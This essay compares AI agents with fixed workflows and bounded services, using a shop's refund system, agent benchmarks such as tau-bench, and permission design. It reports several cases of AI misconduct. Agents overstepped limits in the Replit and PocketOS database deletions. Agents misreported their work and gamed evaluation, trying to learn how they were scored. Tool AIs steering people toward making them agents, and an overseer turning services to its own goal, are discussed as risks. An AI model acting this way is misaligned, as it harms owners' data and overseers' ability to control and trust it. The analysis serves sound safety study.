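Most developers who choose a workflow over an agent are thinking about costs and bugs. In its 2024 guide, Anthropic advises them to look for the simplest solution that works and to add complexity only when it measurably improves the results. For many applications, a single call to a model is enough, with relevant documents and a few examples in the prompt. Following the same rule, Anthropic prefers workflows to agents for well-defined tasks, because agents cost more and take longer, and their errors can compound from one step to the next.

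Suppose 800 of the shop's 1,000 monthly complaints are each about a single damaged item. The workflow can settle each of those with one model call, so an agent's extra cost would have to be justified by how it handles the other 200.

Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) also advises developers to start simple, but it now counts a single agent as simple. Developers should first give the whole task to one agent, with the steps written into its prompt, and split it into a fixed sequence only if the agent can't do it reliably. ("Workflow" has a looser meaning in this guide, since each stage can itself be an agent.) Giving an agent three tools and a paragraph of instructions is indeed less work for a developer than building a flow chart with error branches. But the agent's behaviour is still harder to predict than a fixed sequence's, and that may matter more than the saved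 work to a shop that has to account for every refund.

### Why agents might win anyway

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern, makes the fullest argument that agents will displace the alternatives. In this debate, a "tool AI" only provides information and leaves all action to people. Google Maps is the standard example, because it scores possible routes and displays the best, but the user drives.

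Part of the argument is that people want programs to act for them. Gwern points out that people want to arrive without having to drive more than they want good directions. Human checks also slow a process down. If they take up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. If h is one half, even an infinitely fast program only doubles the speed. The person may eventually stop adding anything useful. In a form of chess where people play with the help of programs, human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

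This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every step, but a weaker one against services, because a service can also act without approval. The shop's workflow pays refunds automatically, so it saves as much time by skipping approval as the agent does.

Gwern's more original claim is that the freedom to act also makes a system better at learning and reasoning. Suppose a program has to find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and each example tells it whether one number is above or below the threshold. It needs roughly 1,000 random examples to locate the threshold to within a thousandth. If it can choose the numbers itself, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs only about ten. In general, choosing the numbers reduces the examples needed for a permitted error ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

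Systems can make similar choices about which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, and which data to train on. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by imitating human games and superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting is useless, and that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train.

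However, most of these choices can also take place inside a service. A translation system chooses which words to focus on, but it only returns a text. AlphaGo learned by playing, but a website could offer the finished program as a service that returns one move at a time. Drexler separates learning from performance because a system can explore freely during development and then stay fixed in use.

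The argument for agents is stronger when the task involves a search. Someone looking for a bug chooses which file to open next based on what they found in the last one, much as the program in the threshold example chooses which number to try. A workflow that sets the list of files in advance loses the advantage of choosing this way.

### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that when somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the best plan for many goals would be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues them. This is because the AI is one of those resources, and may be more capable than anything else the person has. The plan might not openly propose making the AI an agent. It might be a complicated plan that has this effect, or one that leads people to keep consulting the AI and doing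 what it recommends.

A commenter replied that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent, just as Google Maps doesn't send someone to Timbuktu who asks for directions to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains.

Both have a point, because the outcome depends on which plans the tool can consider. A route planner searches only through roads. But if the shop asks a planning system for the cheapest way to handle next year's complaints, an obvious plan is to give the system access to the refund account, and the owner might well agree. The argument gives developers a reason to restrict the plans that a planning service can consider, but it doesn't show that every service tends to become an agent.

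### Whether services can be combined

Richard Ngo discussed CAIS with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubts that people can split every complex task into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he kept revising. It is hard to see how an "understanding" service could pass such an impression to an "essay-writing" service. Ngo accepts that a capable system might have modules inside it, but he worries that requiring people to specify the modules, or even to understand how they connect, would make the system much less competitive than one that learns its own structure.

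A person or a program also has to combine the services for each new task. Ngo imagines an overseer service that does this, and points out that it would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans. If it pursued a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve it. Companies would also have reason to remove people from the process. A chief executive who couldn't improve on one AI's advice, or on how another AI carried it out, would have little left to do, and the combined system might end up with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

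An LLM agent that calls bounded services is a small version of this overseer. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. In that case, they disagree about how well such an arrangement would perform.

Ngo agrees that a superintelligent system made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, and he is sympathetic to the claim that services will take over most difficult intellectual jobs first. But he doubts that the safer design would survive the competition.

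The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested, in response to Gwern, that tools and agents may specialise instead of one displacing the other. Developers use nearly all the computation for a model like GPT-3.5 to train it to predict text from a fixed collection, and a small further step turns it into a chatbot. An agent may similarly be a thin layer on top of a large model that does most of the intellectual work. Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them. His argument concerns where a model's intelligence comes from, so it doesn't limit what the thin layer can do once it has tools. The division of computation may also differ for models trained extensively on agent tasks.

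### A tool economy and an agent economy

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates what an economy might lose by doing without agents. It compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI can replace them completely. Leaving out some detail, output Y in the two worlds is:

- **Tool World:** Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)
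- **Agent World:** Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, and α is 0.35. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent is worth, from 1 to 10. Agents also work as researchers, which makes A grow faster. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers between 10% and 90% more productive, but their number still depends on the human population. In Agent World, an economy can add workers and researchers by buying more computing hardware.

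Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with different values for the uncertain quantities. On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%, and the agent economy was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth raise that last average. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, the agent economy would be only about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grew faster in roughly 2% of runs.

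Much of the gap follows from the model's assumptions. Tool World is short of workers by definition, and the model treats agents as perfect substitutes for people. It also assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, and that the transition causes no lasting unemployment or unrest. Even under these assumptions, Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other benefits up to 2045 were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. Anyone who thinks that agents carry a serious risk of catastrophe would readily value the benefits that highly.

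Drexler's proposal also differs from Tool World. His services could automate any human task, including research, so the number of people wouldn't limit them either. The RAND figures estimate the cost of keeping people in every job, which could be far higher than the cost of building bounded services instead of open-ended agents.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

Much of this debate depends on whether a fixed arrangement of services can do as well as an agent. In 2024 there was good evidence that it could. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built a workflow for repairing software and tried it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source projects. It works in three stages:

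1. **Locate:** the model reads the problem report and a list of the project's files, picks out suspicious files, and narrows these down to particular functions and lines. A text search adds files that the model may have missed.
2. **Repair:** the model writes 40 candidate fixes.
3. **Check:** the model writes tests that should reproduce the problem. Ordinary code runs these along with the project's existing tests, filters the candidates by the results, and submits the fix that occurs most often among those left.

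The model never chooses the next step. The workflow solved 96 of the 300 problems (32%), the best result of any open-source system, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent, an open-source agent, solved between 18% and 23%, depending on the model it used, at $1.62 to $2.53 per problem.

Some agents did better than Agentless. The best commercial system solved 43%, and MentatBot reached 38% with GPT-4o, the same model as Agentless. Their makers hadn't released the code, so nobody could check how they did it. The workflow also had an obvious weakness in its third stage. It produced tests that seemed to reproduce the problem in 213 cases, but only 94 of those tests gave the right result when run on the correct fix. An agent can investigate a puzzling test result, whereas this workflow moves on to its next rule.

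Xia and colleagues partly blamed the models of the time for the agents' poor results. Agents could take 30 or 40 turns on a problem, used tools imprecisely, and often failed to recognise misleading information, so one wrong step could ruin the rest of the attempt. Models have since improved. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an agent running Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 workplace tasks at about 36 cents each, and nine models from five companies completed more than 80%. The tasks were different and the agents weren't compared with a workflow, but agents now make this kind of mistake much less often.

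A fair comparison has to change only the arrangement of steps. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) sets out a design that keeps the model, tasks, tools, step limits, scoring and cost accounting the same. The 2024 results don't meet this standard, because Xia and colleagues took the agents' scores from public leaderboards and earlier papers, and many of the agents used other models. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) comes closer by giving hand-built workflows and an agent the same tools. It reports that the agent needs more computation and calls the difference the "agentic tax".

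Two further comparisons include success rates. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) compares a pipeline with an orchestrator on a benchmark of visual puzzles. *OOPMAS* (2026) presents a system that writes a new workflow for every question and compares it with AFlow, which searches in advance for one good workflow to use on all questions.

| Comparison | Steps fixed in advance | Steps chosen for the case |
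|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, software repair | 32% at $0.70 | 18–23% at $1.62–2.53 |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 57.5% at $0.25 | 67.25% at $0.62 |
| *OOPMAS*, weak model (GPT-5-nano) | 65.4% | 51.0% |
| *OOPMAS*, strong model (GPT-5.2) | About 65% | 92.4% |

The orchestrator solved more of the puzzles than the pipeline, but each success cost about 92 cents, compared with 43 cents for the pipeline. Orchestrators differ in how much they decide for themselves, so this result doesn't show that discretion caused the whole gain.

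The *OOPMAS* results are the most informative, because only the strength of the model changes between the last two rows. The weak model wrote unreliable code when it had to design a workflow for each question, and did better with a fixed workflow. The strong model's own workflows did much better than the fixed one. This fits the history of software repair, where fixed steps did well while models were poor at choosing their own. But *OOPMAS* evaluates its own system, and the fixed workflow oddly gained nothing from a much stronger model. A better fixed workflow might have closed some of the gap. The system also differs from an agent in a loop, which chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

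The comparisons support dividing the shop's complaints between a workflow and an agent. The workflow can handle complaints about a single damaged item cheaply, and an agent with a strong model is likely to do better on unusual ones. The shop then has to sort the complaints correctly, because an unusual complaint that reaches the workflow gets a standard answer.

### Demand for agents

Gwern predicted that people would choose agents because agents do the whole job. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes close to measuring whether they can. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects where the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable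 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The index doesn't include workflows, so it can't show that agents beat them. But freelance projects vary so much that writing a workflow for each one would often take longer than doing the project. One would expect agents to have their greatest advantage on such projects, and they improved at them very quickly.

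Companies also sell agents to consumers. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That December, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts that a user connects. The number of Muse accounts is strong evidence that people want more than advice, although people who set up an account may not rely on the agent every day.

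### Safety is a separate question

A system can be capable and popular and still do harm. *WorkBench Revisited* counts side effects separately from success, and its best agent caused them in 1.9% of tasks. A company that gave it 1,000 such tasks a day could expect about 19 with side effects. Most companies would accept that many misplaced calendar entries, but not that many payments to the wrong people.

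The success rates in the table above don't measure how much damage the workflow or the agent did when it failed. RAND's model can't be used to compare that damage either, because it assumes agents are safe. The argument that bounded services are safer therefore still rests mainly on reasoning like Drexler's, which Ngo largely accepts, and the recent success of agents does little to weaken it.

Fixed steps don't guarantee safety. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading software lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour in 2012. That software followed rules people had written. It was dangerous because it could spend huge sums faster than anyone could step in, and a workflow with the same access could do the same.

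A personal agent has wide access and a job with no obvious end, so it is further from Drexler's bounded services than the shop's complaint agent is. Its owner can bring it closer by limiting which accounts it can use, how much it can spend and how long each task can last. The agent can still choose its own steps within those limits.

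## Can an agent be tested the way a service is?

Before a shop lets software pay refunds, it needs to know how often the software will get them wrong. Developers have standard ways to find this out for a service. Those methods also work on the ordinary code around an agent's model, but testing the model's choices requires repeated runs and statistics.

### How developers test a service

A unit test runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the developer expects. For refund(order, amount), a developer might create an order on which the customer has paid £80 and write these tests:

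- Refund £40. The service should confirm it and leave £40 to refund.
- Refund £90. The service should return an error and leave the balance at £80.
- Refund £40 three times. The third call should return an error.

The tests use a fake card network, so they move no money and take milliseconds. Developers usually rerun them after every change to the code. If a test passed before a change and fails after it, the change probably caused the failure.

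A contract test checks that caller and provider still agree on the interface. The shop's website might rely on a field called "status" in every reply from the refund service. Its developers record this in a file of example requests and replies, and the service's developers run each new version against the file. If they rename the field "state", the test fails before any customer notices. (This is a much narrower check than the behavioural contracts that researchers have proposed for agents.)

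Once the service is in use, its owner tracks speed and errors. Typical targets might be that 99% of calls get a reply within 300 milliseconds and that fewer than one in 1,000 end in a server fault. These targets are statistical, but they cover only whether the service replies and how quickly. The owner relies on unit tests to show that the replies are right. This works because the developer knows the correct result in advance, and code that gives it once will normally give it again.

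### What changes when the software picks its steps

A unit test for the shop's agent could supply the complaint about the broken lamp and check that the agent calls refund(1182, 40) and then sends an apology. An agent that asked for a photograph first would fail, although the shop might be happy with that. The developer could add the photograph as another acceptable path, but a ten-step run can follow tens of thousands of paths, many of which may be acceptable.

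An agent's actions affect people and systems outside it, and their reactions shape what it does next, so a test has to supply those reactions. If the agent asks a customer for a photograph, for example, the test has to provide the customer's reply. A simulated card network may need only a few fixed replies, but a simulated customer has to answer questions the developer didn't anticipate.

Results also vary between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where possible, and still got different outcomes. Some of the remaining variation comes from the servers. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. When two candidates for the model's next word are almost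 tied, that small change can affect which one it picks, and a different word early in a run can lead to a different tool call.

A developer who reruns the same complaint learns little about how an agent will handle differently worded ones. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates sampling stability (how much a model's choices vary when the same prompt runs again) from perturbation stability (how much they vary when seemingly irrelevant details change). Changing the language can also matter a great deal. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated a set of customer-service tasks into Japanese. On 80 retail tasks that needed no other repairs, the model Kimi-K3 succeeded 84% of the time in English and 48% in Japanese. One likely reason is that an instruction about output format, harmless in English, led it to send Japanese customers machine-readable data instead of sentences.

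The model can also change while the shop's own code stays the same. Even the same model may perform differently depending on which company runs it. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* compares those companies using the same tasks, simulated customer and grading.

Developers can still test an agent's tools in the ordinary way, because the tools are services. They can also test the harness by replacing the model with a short script that requests a £150 refund, then checking that the harness asks staff for approval. This test has one correct result and is repeatable, but it can't measure how often the real model would request such a refund.

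### What to grade

A tester can grade the state in which the agent leaves the shop's records, the trajectory, or what the agent tells the customer. Each choice can let a bad run pass and make a good run fail:

| What the tester grades | A bad run that passes | A good run that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The agent refunds the right £40 without checking who the customer is | The customer accepts a new lamp, but the tester allowed only for a refund |
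| Trajectory | The agent makes the right calls in the right order, but its email promises £80 | The agent sends the email before the refund instead of after it |
| Answer | The agent writes that it has refunded £40, but never did | The agent refunds "the price of one lamp", and the test searches for "£40" |

A tester can catch a missing refund by checking the records, however fluently the agent writes. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, uses this approach in its benchmarks. In its *τ³-Bench*, success depends on whether the agent made the right changes to a database, such as freezing a card, regardless of how convincing the conversation was.

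Records alone don't show how the agent reached its result. The earlier finding that Claude 3.7 often reached the right result while breaking a procedural rule came from reading whole runs. However, comparing a run with a single reference path is too strict, so testers often use human or machine judges, who may disagree. *K-Bench* (2026) had three judges grade 1,602 runs of nine models on real scientific requests, and the number of models that cleared the pass mark depended on which judges were on the panel.

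In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate evaluation agent computes the score on data that the tested agent can't reach, and an auditing agent reads each trajectory for signs of cheating. These precautions matter because an agent, unlike a plain service, can try to learn how it is scored and work towards a good score instead of doing the task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had tried to learn how they were scored.

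### tau-bench

A widely used test for agents like the shop's is tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built around a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The shop has 500 invented customers, 1,000 orders, 15 tools, a written policy and 115 tasks. The airline has 50 tasks and more complicated rules. One of the shop's tasks goes like this:

1. A language model plays the customer, Mei Davis. Its hidden instruction is to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money.
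2. The agent has the policy and the tools but not the instruction, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her.
3. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. The agent has to look up the prices, tell her what each option would save, and carry out the better one.
4. When she ends the conversation, code compares the database with the only correct version, in which she has returned the bottle and exchanged nothing. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

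The run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The agent can look things up in any order without losing credit.

Yao and colleagues avoid tasks with several good outcomes. They wrote each instruction so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final database state, and revised it after reading trial runs. This makes grading fast and objective, but it excludes cases like the matching pair of lamps, where people could reasonably disagree about the right settlement. They also acknowledge that a run can score 1 and still break the policy, for example if the agent processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm.

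### Passing once and passing every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Its older counterpart, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but an agent normally gets only one attempt at a customer's complaint.

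If a tester runs each task n times and c of those runs succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose four out of five runs succeed. There are ten possible pairs of runs, and six of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

Agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the others also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or 0.58. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its average is again 90%, and its pass^8 is 0.90.

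All of these agents would get about 100 of every 1,000 complaints wrong if the complaints resembled the test tasks. But if an agent always fails on one kind of complaint, the shop could find that kind with a single round of testing and send those complaints to staff. It couldn't do this if the failures were spread evenly over every kind. For a given average success rate, a higher pass^k means the failures are easier to predict.

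In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. With the same 61.2% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures must have been concentrated on certain tasks.

Average scores have since risen a long way. With a corrected scoring method, Yano and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87% on the airline tasks and 81% on the retail tasks. On their Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scored 91% on the airline tasks, 85% on the retail tasks, and 99% on a newer set of tasks about phone problems.

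Harder tasks still bring scores down. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* adds a simulated bank whose rules are scattered over 698 documents, and a typical task needs information from 18 or 19 of them. *CHI-Bench* (2026) covers administrative work in healthcare. At the easier end, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The scores for single and repeated runs compare as follows:

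| Test and model | Average over single runs | All runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, retail, GPT-4o | 61.2% | Under 25% (8 runs) |
| Sierra, banking, GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 runs) |
| Sierra, banking, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 runs) |
| *CHI-Bench*, GLM-5.1 | 18.7% | 12.0% (3 runs) |
| Kryukov and Petrov, Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 86% or 90% (3 runs) |

The last figure follows from their totals. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted each of the 21 tasks three times, passing 58 of the 63 runs and 20 of the tasks at least once. The task it never passed accounts for three of the five failures. The other two failures were on either one task or two, so it passed 18 or 19 tasks every time.

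A single run per task can therefore mislead. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran 200 tasks from a later version of tau-bench 50 times each. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. The researchers had used one of the three models to select the 200 tasks from 278, so the share with mixed results may be lower in the full set. None of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026.

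### Whether reliability keeps up

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second was 26 airline tasks from tau-bench.

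One way to measure consistency separately from success is to give each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. Four successes in five runs give a score of only 0.36. An agent that fails every run of every task is perfectly consistent, so the score is only useful alongside a success rate.

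Over the 24 months, agents' average success rose much faster than their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, resistance to disturbances and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. From run to run, agents tended to take similar kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

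Newer models did get noticeably better at judging their own chances of success and at following the rules. The most common breach on the airline tasks was still a wrong charge or refund, which is the mistake the shop most wants to avoid.

This is the broadest study of its kind, but it had only 26 airline tasks and ran each benchmark with only one harness, and several stronger models have appeared since. The banking results suggest faster progress. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the rate of success on all four runs more than doubled, while average success rose by about half. It is therefore too early to say that reliability has stalled, though it clearly needs its own measurement.

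Part of the inconsistency exists in the models before anyone gives them tools. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. About 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images.

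Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to everyday questions. The exam also uses single questions without tools, so it tests models rather than agents. But its results suggest that the shop's workflow has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the workflow also depends on a model to label each complaint.

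### Faults in the test

Developers usually notice a wrong unit test quickly, because correct code fails it every time. Mistakes in an agent benchmark can go unnoticed for years, because the failures they cause are hard to distinguish from the agent's own. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. Success at a task must require the ability the benchmark is meant to measure (task validity), and the grader must report success if and only if the agent has succeeded (outcome validity).

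tau-bench has had trouble with both. An audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instruction didn't say which of several payment cards to use. The agent had to pick one, and it passed only if it happened to pick the card in the answer key.

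Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring. The benchmark's code treated an empty reply from the agent as a technical fault, retried it, and left the run out of the average if the fault persisted. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave empty replies in half of its airline runs and still scored 93.3%. When they counted those runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. Scores for the strongest models changed little.

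Invalid tasks can also make an agent look less consistent than it is. Suppose an agent handles every valid task perfectly, but one task in ten requires it to guess between two cards. Its average success rate is 95%, but its pass^8 is only about 90%. To check whether invalid tasks explained their results, Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the clean one. Success rates rose on the clean tasks, but consistency did not reliably improve, so invalid tasks can't account for most of the inconsistency.

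The harness can distort results too. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks through shared testing software, partly to eliminate common bugs. Letting models reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most of the comparisons. According to the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the maintainers still had to withdraw one agent's results in December 2025 because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included questions from the test.

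### How many runs are enough

The shop can avoid some of these faults by testing the agent on its own past complaints, with outcomes that its staff have checked. It then has to decide how many runs to pay for. If 300 randomly chosen complaints produce no wrong refunds, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong refunds is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would handle 300 complaints without a wrong refund only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 10,000 complaints a year, a rate just below 1% could still mean nearly 100 wrong refunds.

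Comparing two versions takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has lowered the success rate from 90% to 85%, the shop needs about 700 runs of each version. Kapoor and Stroebl's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that rate, the comparison would cost roughly $2,600, and the shop would have to repeat it whenever the model changed. A large shop may be able to afford that, but rerunning the refund service's unit tests costs almost nothing.

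No number of test runs can show that an agent's error rate is zero, so if code can check a rule that the agent must never break, the harness should enforce it.

### The comparison with distributed systems

Large online services can also produce different results from the same requests, because they run on many machines and messages between them may arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. Engineers handle this by causing faults on purpose, running the system many times and setting targets for failure rates. An engineer who builds such services may therefore argue that, if non-determinism is the problem with testing agents, the tools to deal with it already exist.

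Many of the methods for testing services also work for agents. Rabanser and colleagues used one of them, fault injection, by introducing faults into an agent's tools with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well, usually with only a small drop in success rate. But many of the same models were sensitive to changes in a request's wording that kept its meaning. An ordinary service with a fixed request format never faces such changes.

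For an ordinary distributed system, engineers can also state rules that must hold however the messages arrive, such as that the total refunded must never exceed the total paid. Code can check such a rule in every run, and if a run breaks it, engineers can often replay the messages in the same order to confirm that they have fixed the bug. For an agent, nobody can list all the ways a customer might describe a broken lamp, and there may be no rule that gives the right settlement for each. Changing the agent's instructions to fix how it handles one complaint can also affect how it handles others, so the developers have to rerun the whole set of test complaints.

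tau-bench separates the two sources of variation quite well. Its tools are deterministic, so nothing in the simulated shop arrives late or out of order. Runs of the same task still end differently, because the agent makes different choices and the simulated customer words things differently.

### Which view the results favour

Agents need tests that a plain service doesn't, which gives some support to the view that the two differ in kind. But the need for repeated runs comes from using a language model, which the complaint workflow also uses. A BDI agent with a fixed library of plans can choose its own steps and still behave the same way every time in the same situation. Varying results, a large number of paths and the lack of a single right answer are separate difficulties, and software can have one without the others. This fits better with the view that agency comes in degrees, with several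 thresholds for different purposes.

A provider that offers an agent under contract can report the agent's average success rate and pass^k, measured on the buyer's own cases. The buyer would learn much more from these figures than from the provider's general description of the agent. The contract should also specify when the provider has to measure them again.

The advice to build services instead of agents is strongest for routine complaints. The workflow has only two paths, so the shop can focus all its testing on whether the model picks the right label, which staff can agree on in advance. Work as varied as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index may have no practical workflow to test.

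How reliable an agent has to be also depends on whether people check its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. The shop could therefore begin by having staff approve every refund and record each one they change. It could use those records as test cases in its customers' own words, and stop requiring approval for the kinds of complaint where staff rarely change the refund.

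## Whose authority does an agent act with?

When the shop stops approving refunds one by one, the agent pays customers under a permission the shop gave it in advance. The refund service has always worked this way too, and the shop knows what it is permitting when it lets a program call that service. But when it gives an agent several tools, it learns only afterwards how the agent combined them.

### Permission for a call and permission for an agent

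The refund service checks three things before it pays. The caller must prove its identity, usually with a secret key. The key must permit the operation. The reporting software's key, for example, might allow it to read refunds but not to make them. Finally, the order and amount must satisfy the service's contract. The shop can read its website's code and find every place where the website calls the refund service.

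The agent's calls pass the same checks. The service receives a valid key and a valid amount, but no information about why the agent requested the refund. The key is the same whether the agent is following the shop's instructions, acting on something in the customer's letter, or making a mistake.

Permissions that are sensible separately can also cause harm together. Suppose the shop lets the agent look up any order, because customers forget their order numbers, and email anyone, because it sometimes has to write to the courier. Together, these permissions allow the agent to send one customer's address and purchases to another. Nobody at the shop decided to permit that, and neither tool's check would catch it.

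The same can happen with money. The shop requires staff approval for any refund above £100. A customer reports four broken lamps at £40 each, and the agent works through the letter item by item, refunding each lamp separately. Because the rule applies to each refund rather than the total, the agent pays out £160 without approval, although the owner wanted a person to look at payments that large.

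The shop has three pairs of tools to consider if the agent has three tools, and 45 if it has ten, not counting longer sequences. Restricting an agent to harmless-looking tools doesn't solve this. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that an assistant that can only find and move files could still put confidential ones on a public drive.

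### Least privilege

The usual remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. This is fairly easy for a service, whose job is known in advance. The permissions an agent needs depend on the complaint, which the shop hasn't read when it sets them. If the shop grants enough permissions for every complaint the agent might handle, the agent will have more than it needs for nearly every one.

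The shop can reduce this problem by setting permissions separately for each complaint. Once the customer has logged in, the harness could replace the general tools with refund_this_order(amount) and email_this_customer(text), so the agent can't refund another order or email a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly suggest denying a furniture shop's chatbot access to other customers' data during a session. However, these limits also prevent the agent from writing to the courier or helping someone who received the lamp as a gift and has no account.

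Two deleted databases show what can happen without such limits, even when nobody is attacking the agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him, incorrectly, that he couldn't restore the data. His instruction was only text in the agent's context, and the agent's credentials still allowed the deletion. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

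In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, also lost its live database. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was working on a test system when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway. The volume also held backups. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it allowed any operation. Railway later recovered the data.

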